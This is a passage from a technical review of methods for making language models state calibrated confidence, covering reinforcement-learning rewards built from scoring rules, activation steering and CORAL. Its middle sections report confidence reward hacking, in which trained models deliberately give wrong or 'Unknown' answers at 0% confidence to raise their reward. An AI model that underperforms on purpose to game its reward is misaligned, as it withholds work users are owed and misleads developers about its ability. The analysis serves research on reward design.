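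### A reward for right answers only

Reasoning models mostly learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares the final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0, so the model maximizes its expected reward by always guessing.

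This reward encourages guessing, but it doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it neither directly encourages high confidence nor corrects existing overconfidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, before and after RLVR on HotpotQA. The model was already badly overconfident before training. It answered 39.7% correctly with an ECE of 0.53, so its average confidence was at most about 93%. After training, it answered 63.0% correctly with an ECE of 0.37, and its confidence was even more uniform, between 90% and 100% for almost every answer. AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50.

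### Paying for calibration as well

Damani and colleagues add a calibration penalty to the RLVR reward and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons in writing, gives an answer, analyses what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (q − z)².

The second term is the squared error from the Brier score.

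| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The first term earns p on average. The expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as with any Brier score. Subtracting it from p gives an expected reward of

p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, its true chance of being right, and the reward then averages p². Since p² rises with p, the model also earns a higher reward by choosing the likelier answer. If a model gives Canberra a 60% chance and Sydney a 30% chance, answering Canberra with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while answering Sydney with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

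The correctness term is essential. With the penalty alone, an honest answer earns −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for Canberra. Naming a city that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence earns a higher reward, zero. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.

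### Why log loss can reward wrong answers

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work as a direct replacement for the squared error. The reward would then be 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Honest reporting is still the best policy for any given answer, and it earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, the average reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. A model with an even chance of being right would therefore earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which earns zero. The table shows what an honest model earns on average under four rewards.

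| Chance of being right | Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Correctness and double Brier | Correctness and log loss | Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

The reward rises with every row only in the RLCR column. Failing on purpose earns a higher reward than an honest attempt when the chance of being right is below about 65% with log loss, or below 50% with a doubled Brier penalty.

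Damani and colleagues derive a general condition. Let λ be the payment for a right answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for stating confidence p when the answer turns out right or wrong. Suppose the model finds a slightly better answer, so that p rises by a tiny amount. For that small share of cases, it collects λ and swaps the penalty S(p, 0) for S(p, 1). Its stated confidence also moves slightly, but this hardly matters, because the expected score of a proper rule is flat near the honest value. The better answer therefore never pays less as long as

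S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier score, the left side of the condition is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. This never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 is just enough. For log loss, the left side is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. No fixed reward is enough unless this difference in penalties is bounded, for example by restricting the range of confidence. If the model's confidence must stay between 1/203 and 202/203, the difference is at most ln 202, or about 5.3, and dividing the log loss by ln 202 satisfies the condition.

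### Whether models learn to fail on purpose

An incentive to fail affects a model only if the model learns to exploit it during training. Damani and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. The model can also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with log loss, it did so almost every time and got nothing right. When trained with the Brier version, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the log-loss version didn't collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

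In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find the problem, which they call confidence reward hacking, on realistic questions. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
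|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, because failing on purpose increases the expected reward only when the chance of success is low. Some models did this openly, answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Log loss reduced accuracy more, as expected from its higher limit. When it was divided by 5.3, accuracy was about the same as with the correctness-only reward.

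Hacking also depended on the dataset. On DeepMath-103K, a set of harder maths problems, accuracy fell to almost zero under both the doubled Brier penalty and the undivided log-loss reward. On BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA, the doubled Brier penalty did almost no harm. A developer could therefore see no problem with a flawed reward on one dataset, then lose most of the model's accuracy on another.

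Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee good results either. Tan, Lin and colleagues designed several rewards that meet it but treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers this reward by 0.13 on average compared with stating 70%, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. Under RLCR's reward, both errors lower the average by 0.04. Models trained on rewards that penalize overconfidence more tended to state lower confidence across most combinations of three small models and four datasets. But on the easy DeepMath questions, accuracy under the q + ln(1 − q) reward was 33%, compared with 53% under the correctness-only reward, even though the model had no incentive to answer wrongly.

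### Results on the training tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and, in a separate run, on 15,000 maths problems. They removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the answer from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote 32 responses to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

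They compared RLCR with several ways of getting a confidence score for the RLVR model's answers. They asked the model for its confidence, averaged the token probabilities of its answer, and used a linear probe, a simple model that predicts correctness from the RLVR model's final activations. They also fine-tuned a second Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the answers were right. The HotpotQA test questions came with all the necessary paragraphs, and the maths figures are averages over three datasets.

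| Source of confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, maths | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLVR, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 72.9% | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| RLVR, second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
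| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.26 to 0.10 on maths, and accuracy fell by less than one point. It did about as well as the second model, except that its AUROC on maths was lower, and it doesn't require training and running a separate model.

Much of the improvement on HotpotQA is again in the level of confidence. The Brier score fell from 0.37 under RLVR to 0.21 under RLCR, but a model with RLCR's accuracy that always stated 62% would have scored 0.235. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that RLCR's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since no correction to the RLVR model's stated confidence could have produced it. But the RLVR model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72. Applying Platt scaling to them would correct their level without changing the AUROC, so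 it might have matched RLCR on HotpotQA with far less training. The comparison doesn't include this baseline, which would have failed on maths because the token probabilities there had an AUROC of only 0.52.

RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, which asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a numerical confidence. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Giving the RLVR model the same prompt lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR's responses raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut their length from 249 tokens to 113.

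The gains were smaller on other models. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 under RLVR and 0.09 under RLCR, but AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. With Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Training the confidence separately

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) instead avoids the incentive to fail by fixing the model's answer before training and rewarding only the confidence it then states, on a scale from 0 to 10. Log loss is safe to use here because the model can't improve its score by choosing a worse answer. The method clips the loss so that an extreme confidence score can't incur an unlimited penalty. The drawback is that this stage of training doesn't teach the model to answer better.

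Damani and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with the Brier score, starting from the RLVR model and training only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that a model fresh from RLVR may vary its outputs too little to learn well, and that learning to answer and to judge answers at the same time may help with both. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

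### Rewards built from risk thresholds

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user's tolerance for mistakes. A user who sets a threshold t of 75% wants an answer only if it has at least a 75% chance of being right. To encourage this, training can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is −3 at this threshold. Answering then scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

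In the first attempt, each training prompt included a random threshold t, and these rewards were used directly. This didn't work, because the model refused about equally often whatever the threshold. It refused too much even at t = 0, where a wrong answer has no penalty.

Their second version has the model state a confidence p instead. The training program assumes that the model answers when p is at least t and declines otherwise, works out the reward for every threshold between 0 and 1, and takes the average. After rescaling the payments so that a wrong answer always costs 1, and weighting all thresholds equally, they get

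2pz − p².

Across users with every possible tolerance for mistakes, a model with confidence p would receive an average of 2p − p², or 1 − (1 − p)², for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. These are exactly RLCR's rewards. Averaging over tolerances gives the model much more information than a single threshold, which teaches it only whether its confidence is above or below one value. When Damani and colleagues gave a model 0.5 points for declining to answer, its ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.31.

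In the third version, the model does not have to state its confidence. PPO trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will earn. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The calibration error below is a variant of ECE that smooths over confidence levels instead of using bins.

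| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3-4B, averaged thresholds | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 0.208 |

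The small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones far better than GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. GPT-5's Brier score was barely better than the 0.218 it would have received by stating 68% every time. The comparison favours the small model because it was trained for this kind of task, while GPT-5 was only prompted. With only 100 problems, chance may also have affected the result. The critic's good result is more surprising because it is a by-product of ordinary PPO training. To use the critic, a developer has to keep it running alongside the model.

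Wu and colleagues also trained versions that state a confidence for each step of a solution, using only the final result as feedback. One version multiplied the step confidences to get an overall confidence. This lets a model be overconfident at every step, since ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%. Another version used the lowest step confidence instead, which gives the model a reason to find the weakest step. This version raised AUROC for individual steps from 0.741 to 0.788, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right.

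### Adding confidence in the reasoning

RLCR rewards high confidence in a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it is faulty. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model state separate confidences in its reasoning, r, and its answer, a. They keep RLCR's reward for a and subtract a penalty. The penalty is proportional to (a − r)² when the answer is right, which encourages the two confidences to agree, and to r² when the answer is wrong.

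Averaged over six maths datasets, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was 0.40 under RLVR, 0.22 under RLCR and 0.18 under RL-ARC. With Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC had only slightly lower ECE than RLCR (0.15 against 0.16) but clearly higher AUROC (0.83 against 0.76).

In theory, when both extra penalties are used, a model no longer maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. If both have a weight of 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model gets the most reward on average by stating 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. RL-ARC therefore encourages some underconfidence, which helps a model that is still overconfident but could hurt one that isn't.

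Lee and Lee's results also cast doubt on the idea that RLCR preserves accuracy. In their runs, Qwen2.5-7B answered 56.9% of the maths problems correctly after RLVR and 54.8% after RLCR. For a Llama 8B model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 59.5% and 52.1%. RL-ARC recovered more than half of that loss, reaching 56.7%. The theorem for RLCR concerns the best possible policy, and training with a limited number of examples may fall well short of that policy.

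### Several answers with a confidence each

Some questions, such as which disease explains a few symptoms, have several plausible answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to such questions. The model lists several answers with a confidence for each, and its reward is one point for each correct answer minus the average squared error of its confidences. The prompts that ask for several guesses work similarly, but this method also trains the model on the task.

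Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to list three diagnoses for each patient in DDXPlus, a medical dataset. The lists averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses and used 510 tokens, compared with 0.65 and 1,378 for three separate answers from an ordinary RLCR model. But the lists are worse for a user who wants one answer, because the first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model's single answer.

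### Checkable answers and varied confidence

Apart from Leng and colleagues' remedies, all these methods need a reliable way to mark answers during training. Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers because marking errors had made training unstable. On HotpotQA they required an exact match with the answer key. If the answer in the key is "New York City" and the model writes "NYC", it loses the reward. The model therefore learns to state its chance of matching the key, which may be lower than its chance of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also doesn't cover partly correct answers.

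The model also has to try out different confidence levels. Suppose it gets a question wrong in all 32 responses and states 100% each time. Every response gets a reward of −1, so none is above average and training reinforces none of them. If one response states 60% instead, it gets −0.36 and becomes more likely. A model that always states 100% may never produce such a response, which could be why a short warm-up helped on maths. Before reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. AUROC after RLCR training was then 0.78, compared with 0.67 without the warm-up.

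Finally, these methods assume that confidence learned on checkable tasks will be meaningful elsewhere. RLCR had an average ECE of 0.21 on six question sets unlike its HotpotQA training data, compared with 0.46 for RLVR. But those questions also had short answers that someone could mark right or wrong. No program can compute this reward for a legal opinion or a business plan, where a user may need a confidence estimate just as much.

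## Activation steering of stated confidence

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning train a model to state more accurate confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue for correcting stated confidence more directly, through the model's activations. They think the activations already contain a good estimate of how likely the model is to answer correctly, but that the confidence it writes comes from a separate signal largely unrelated to that estimate. They call overconfidence "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". If a model claims 95% confidence in diagnoses that it gets right 40% of the time, its activations should contain an estimate close to 40%. Their method finds the signal behind the stated confidence and raises or lowers it while the model runs, until the stated confidence matches the internal estimate.

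Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that stated confidence may mostly reflect that separate signal, which may be how ready a model is to stand by its answer. He had four models answer questions and rate their confidence, and only afterwards told them to choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher.

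### How a steering vector is built

In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) recounts that he and his colleagues first used the term "steering vector" for a vector that makes an unchanged model write one particular sentence. Later they averaged the vectors for positive Yelp reviews, subtracted the average for negative ones, and added the difference to a small GPT-2 model as it wrote. The sentence "the desserts were very bland" did not change at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, but at 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty". Steering a positive review toward negative eventually produced "taste is bitter taste is bitter", so too much strength can ruin the text.

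The same recipe works for confidence. A researcher collects activations from cases where the model states high confidence and from cases where it states low confidence, then subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean activation under high stated confidence − mean activation under low stated confidence.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 2) under high confidence and (1, 2) under low. The vector would be the difference, (3, 0), because only the first number changes with confidence. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and most of them change a little.

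To get both high and low confidence on the same question, Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of one prompt. In every version, they asked the model to rate its chance of solving a problem, but not to solve it. In one they also told the model to assume it was probably wrong, in another they called it a capable problem solver, and in a third they added nothing. They counted ratings above 75% as high and those below 25% as low. For each question that produced both, they subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence average, then averaged these differences over all such questions.

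Subtracting activations within the same question cancels features of that question, such as its topic and difficulty. This is also said to control for prompt wording, but that is doubtful because the statements of high and low confidence come from differently worded prompts. The vector may partly represent an instruction to sound cautious, which makes it harder to interpret, though it can still change the stated confidence.

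To steer, they pick one layer and replace the activation h with

h + α × v̂,

where v̂ points in the same direction as v and is as long as the average activation at that layer. A strength of α = 0.5 therefore adds a vector half as long as a typical activation, which is a substantial push. Positive values should raise stated confidence and negative ones lower it. Adding the vector at every token of the reply worked slightly better than adding it at the end of the prompt as well.

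The table shows the average confidence, in per cent, that three base models stated on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Strength α | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 18.2 | 23.1 | 29.3 |
| −0.50 | 29.3 | 51.4 | 35.7 |
| −0.25 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| 0 | 45.3 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| 0.25 | 55.1 | 64.7 | 82.1 |
| 0.50 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 84.3 |
| 0.75 | 85.8 | 99.0 | 92.5 |

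This shows that the vector influences the stated number and isn't just correlated with it. Miao and Ungar describe the response as approximately linear. That fits Llama fairly well, but Mistral's confidence doesn't change between steering strengths of 0 and 0.25, then jumps by 24 points. Qwen hardly responds on some other questions. On TruthfulQA, its average stated confidence rises only from 52.6% to 64.1% over the whole range from −0.75 to 0.75.

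### From a probe's estimate to a steering strength

Miao and Ungar choose a steering strength for each question, in two stages. Using the same strength for every question would raise or lower all the stated confidences together, much like a correction applied afterwards.

The first stage estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. The model answers each training question 50 times. A linear probe learns to predict the share of correct answers from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it starts answering. Isotonic regression, fitted on separate validation questions, then corrects the probe's output to give the target confidence.

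The second stage finds the steering strength that should make the model state the target confidence. Miao and Ungar try strengths from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.1, on the validation questions and record the average stated confidence at each one. They fit a smooth rising curve to these averages and use it to look up the strength that corresponds to the target confidence.

Say the probe gives a MATH question a 40% chance of being solved by Llama. In the table, Llama states 45.3% on average at α = 0 and 37.4% at α = −0.25. The target is 5.3 points below the first figure, and the two figures are 7.9 points apart. A straight line between them gives

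α = −0.25 × 5.3 / 7.9 ≈ −0.17.

A question with a target of 60% would need about 0.33. The actual method uses a smooth curve and finer steps, so its values would differ slightly.

The curve describes an average question, which limits the method's precision. Suppose Llama, without steering, would state 45% on one question and 60% on another, and the probe gives both a target of 40%, so both get α = −0.17. If steering lowers each number by about five points, the model states 40% on the first question and 55% on the second. The method doesn't account for what the model would have stated on each question without steering, so it works best when the unsteered numbers hardly vary.

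### Results on MATH

The next table gives the calibration results, all for base models. The squared error is the average squared difference between a question's mean stated confidence and the share of its 50 answers that were correct.

| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, SteerConf | ECE, steered | Squared error, unsteered | Squared error, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
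| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

Steering lowered ECE by a factor of 4.0 for Llama, 10.6 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen. The paper states the range as 4 to 7 times, but its own figures give a range of 3.4 to 10.6.

Miao and Ungar use "Brier score" for the squared error between a model's stated confidence and how often it solves the question, whereas the usual Brier score compares confidence with whether each single answer is right or wrong. If a model solves a question half the time and states 50%, its error is zero on their measure and 0.25 on the usual one. Their values therefore look far better than the Brier scores of methods that rate individual answers.

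The steered numbers probably separate easy questions from hard ones, though the paper reports no AUROC, which would measure this directly. A low ECE isn't enough to show it, because a model that stated the same number every time could also have one. The squared errors make it unlikely that this is what happened. If Llama solved half the questions 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, the best single number to state every time, 50%, would have a squared error of 0.09, almost four times the 0.024 that steering achieved.

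### How much of this is due to steering

That separation comes mainly from the probe. The probe learned from graded answers which activations go with correct answers, and isotonic regression adjusted its estimates to match observed accuracy. Steering only makes the model state the resulting estimate. If that estimate is 40%, a developer could print "40%" next to the answer without changing the activations.

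The published comparison doesn't include reporting the probe's figure directly, so nobody can tell whether the remaining error of about ten points per question comes from the probe or from imprecise steering. The steered number could be better than the probe's if the model's own variation in confidence adds useful information, or worse if that variation is noise. Reporting the probe's figure is an established method. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) trains a classifier on the activations from which a model generates its answer, and uses the classifier's probability that the answer is correct as the confidence. Damani and colleagues also included such a probe in their comparison with RLCR.

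Recalibrating the stated number is another missing baseline. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for the stated confidence of four models. Isotonic regression on separate questions reduced it to between 0.005 and 0.032, so a large drop in ECE is possible without access to the model's activations. The models and questions were different, so this doesn't show which method would do better on MATH. Isotonic regression also can't supply the probe's information about individual questions.

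The table also does not include a fine-tuned model, although Miao and Ungar discuss ConfTuner as related work. The only competing published method in the table is SteerConf, which uses cautious and confident prompts. For Llama, SteerConf tripled the unsteered error. SteerConf is at a disadvantage here because it relies on instructions, and base models have not been trained to follow them.

The test results also can't be compared directly with the ECE values in earlier sections, because the model rates its chances before it answers. Every attempt at a question therefore gets the same confidence. If the model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts, all ten count as 60% likely to be right, and a user can't tell the correct attempts from the incorrect ones. Methods that rate a finished answer may help users distinguish them.

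The stated confidence is also an average over 50 replies. Suppose the true accuracy is 40% and the steered model writes 20% in half of its replies and 60% in the other half. The average matches the true accuracy, but a user who asks once gets a number that is 20 points off, and would have to generate 50 replies to get the average.

### Steering how doubtful an answer sounds

Sometimes the doubt should appear in the answer itself, as in "I think it was Bournemouth, but I'm not sure", and printing the probe's number doesn't do this. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) use steering to try to make a model sound doubtful when its sampled answers disagree.

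Each question gets two scores from 0 to 1. Verbal uncertainty is how doubtful the wording of the answer sounds, as judged by a larger Llama model. Semantic uncertainty is the rescaled semantic entropy of ten sampled answers, so it is high when the answers have many different meanings. The steering vector is the average activation for the questions that the model answered with the most hedging, minus the average for those it answered with the least.

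For answers that a separate detector flags as probable hallucinations, meaning false statements the model has made up, they add this vector with strength

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty,

limited to values between zero and a fixed maximum. If the samples disagree widely (0.9) but the answer sounds certain (0.1), the strength is 0.8, or the maximum if that is lower. If the samples agree (0.1) and the answer is hedged (0.4), the difference is negative and α is zero. Unlike Miao and Ungar's method, this one takes account of how the model already answers the question. But it can only add doubt, so it does nothing for a model that hedges too much.

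Ji and colleagues tested four chat models on three sets of short factual questions. The table gives the averages before and after steering.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
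| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% in relative terms, while correct answers fell by one or two percentage points. Refusals account for much of the improvement, although Ji and colleagues aimed for nuanced hedging instead. For Llama 8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 points. The model gave fewer wrong answers of any kind because it refused more often, which accounts for 6.7 points, and it hedged more of the wrong answers it still gave, which accounts for the other 3.4. The split was similar for Mistral, but hedging accounted for more than half of the drop for Qwen and the larger Llama.

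Some of the effect also doesn't depend on which vector is used. A random vector of the same strength lowered Llama 8B's rate of confident wrong answers on TriviaQA from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real vector. The real vector did much better than the random one on the other two question sets. On NQ-Open, for example, it lowered the rate from 40.2% to 26.2%, while the random vector lowered it to 35.2%.

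Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so the paper also tests probes that predict both uncertainties from the activations. With these probes, Llama 8B's average rate of confident wrong answers was 26.8%, so they kept a little over half of the improvement achieved with sampling. On TriviaQA, the rate was 22.3%, only one percentage point below the unsteered rate.

The target, semantic uncertainty, is a weakness of this method too, because it measures agreement among sampled answers rather than correctness. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked to divide a third by a half and repeatedly answered 6 instead of two thirds. Semantic entropy was zero, so the method would have left this answer sounding certain.

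### CORAL: correcting the answer as well

Making a model's stated confidence more accurate through steering does not correct a wrong answer. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) presents a method intended to improve both the answer and its confidence on multiple-choice questions.

CORAL runs the model once for each option and averages its activations over the tokens of that option. A small neural network, trained on 8,400 to 10,000 labelled questions, uses them to predict how far the option's probability p_j is from the ideal value. That distance is 1 − p_j if the option is right and −p_j if it is wrong. CORAL subtracts the average prediction, so that the corrections r_j add up to zero, and computes

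new p_j = max(p_j + γ × r_j, 0), divided by the sum of these values over all options.

The strength γ worked best at 1. At that strength, if a model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the network predicts corrections of −0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, the new probabilities are 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The answer therefore changes from the first option to the second. Temperature scaling cannot change the answer, because it keeps the options in the same order.

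Miao and colleagues call their method inference-time steering, but its formula changes the option probabilities, not the activations. The method is closer to Thermometer and ATS, which also use activations to correct the output. Their comparison includes Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which does edit activations. It adds vectors to selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, to make answers more truthful. The table shows accuracy and ECE for the chat version of Mistral 7B.

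| Test | Unsteered | ITI | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3%, 0.185 | 59.0%, 0.177 | 64.2%, 0.033 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 61.4%, 0.032 | 61.5%, 0.120 | 74.9%, 0.031 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7%, 0.150 | 66.7%, 0.163 | 74.4%, 0.088 |

CORAL improved accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three tests. The paper reports an average relative gain of 10%, which is 5.9 percentage points. Most of that gain comes from RACE, and accuracy on the other two tests rose by an average of 1.6 points. The calibration gains on MMLU are large, but CORAL was trained on thousands of labelled MMLU questions, and the comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which needs far fewer labelled questions.

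ITI's poor results fit other evidence that adding a vector rarely turns wrong answers into right ones, which seems to be much harder than changing how sure a model sounds. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe separated right from wrong answers in a medical test with an AUROC of 0.716. However, vectors meant to correct errors in general lowered accuracy, and vectors for specific types of failure left it about the same. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), steering fixed some of 512 test problems and spoiled others, and steering at more points mainly increased the number spoiled. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers one reason. On two question sets, a vector built to favour correct answers favoured wrong ones when those were more probable to begin with.

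### What steering requires

Like Thermometer and ATS, both steering methods need access to the model's activations, so outsiders can use them only on models whose weights they can download.

The methods also assume that confidence corresponds to roughly one direction in the activations. However, *U-Space* (2026) identifies four categories of uncertainty, including ambiguity, and steers a model along each separately, so a single confidence vector may mix several of them. Even for simpler behaviours, a vector that works on average can fail on particular inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that vectors built from contrasting examples push behaviour the wrong way on many inputs, in the same three model families that Miao and Ungar used. It did not test stated confidence, but an average response curve would hide such failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering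 Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in much the same direction as their average, which a developer can check in advance.

Miao and Ungar's second stage also depends on a stable response to α, and the evidence for that is weak. When they applied the base Llama's vector to its chat version, average stated confidence was 85.8% at α = −0.25 and 39.2% at α = −0.50. A target of 60% falls between these values, where an error of 0.05 in α changes stated confidence by about nine points. For the base Llama on MMLU, average stated confidence at α = 0, where steering adds nothing, is 48.5% in one of their tables and 18.7% in another. A difference in the prompts could explain this, in which case a developer would have to measure the response to α again after every change of prompt.

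The effect of steering also depends on the token position. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that steering at the first token of the answer or at two other control positions had no effect on stated confidence.

Steering with a confidence vector can also change more than the stated number. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, built a vector for each of three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Steering with these vectors raised stated confidence by about one point or lowered it by three to five, on a scale from 0 to 9. It also changed how often a model wrote "Wait" or "But" after proposing an answer and then rechecked its work. Steering towards confidence from the middle of the reasoning shortened it by about 1,300 tokens on average, and steering towards doubt lengthened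 it by up to 2,500, with little effect on accuracy. In one of Kumaran's models, Gemma 4 31B, steering along a direction for stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer. Miao and Ungar avoid such side effects by asking for the confidence in a separate run that doesn't affect the model's answer.

Finally, a steering vector can change a model's stated confidence but doesn't determine what it should be, so the target has to come from another source. Miao and Ungar get the target from a probe trained on graded answers, and Ji and colleagues get theirs from disagreement among samples. If the probe estimates an 80% chance of a correct answer on a question that the model solves 30% of the time, accurate steering will make the model state 80% confidence.

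## Does the model already hold the information it fails to state?

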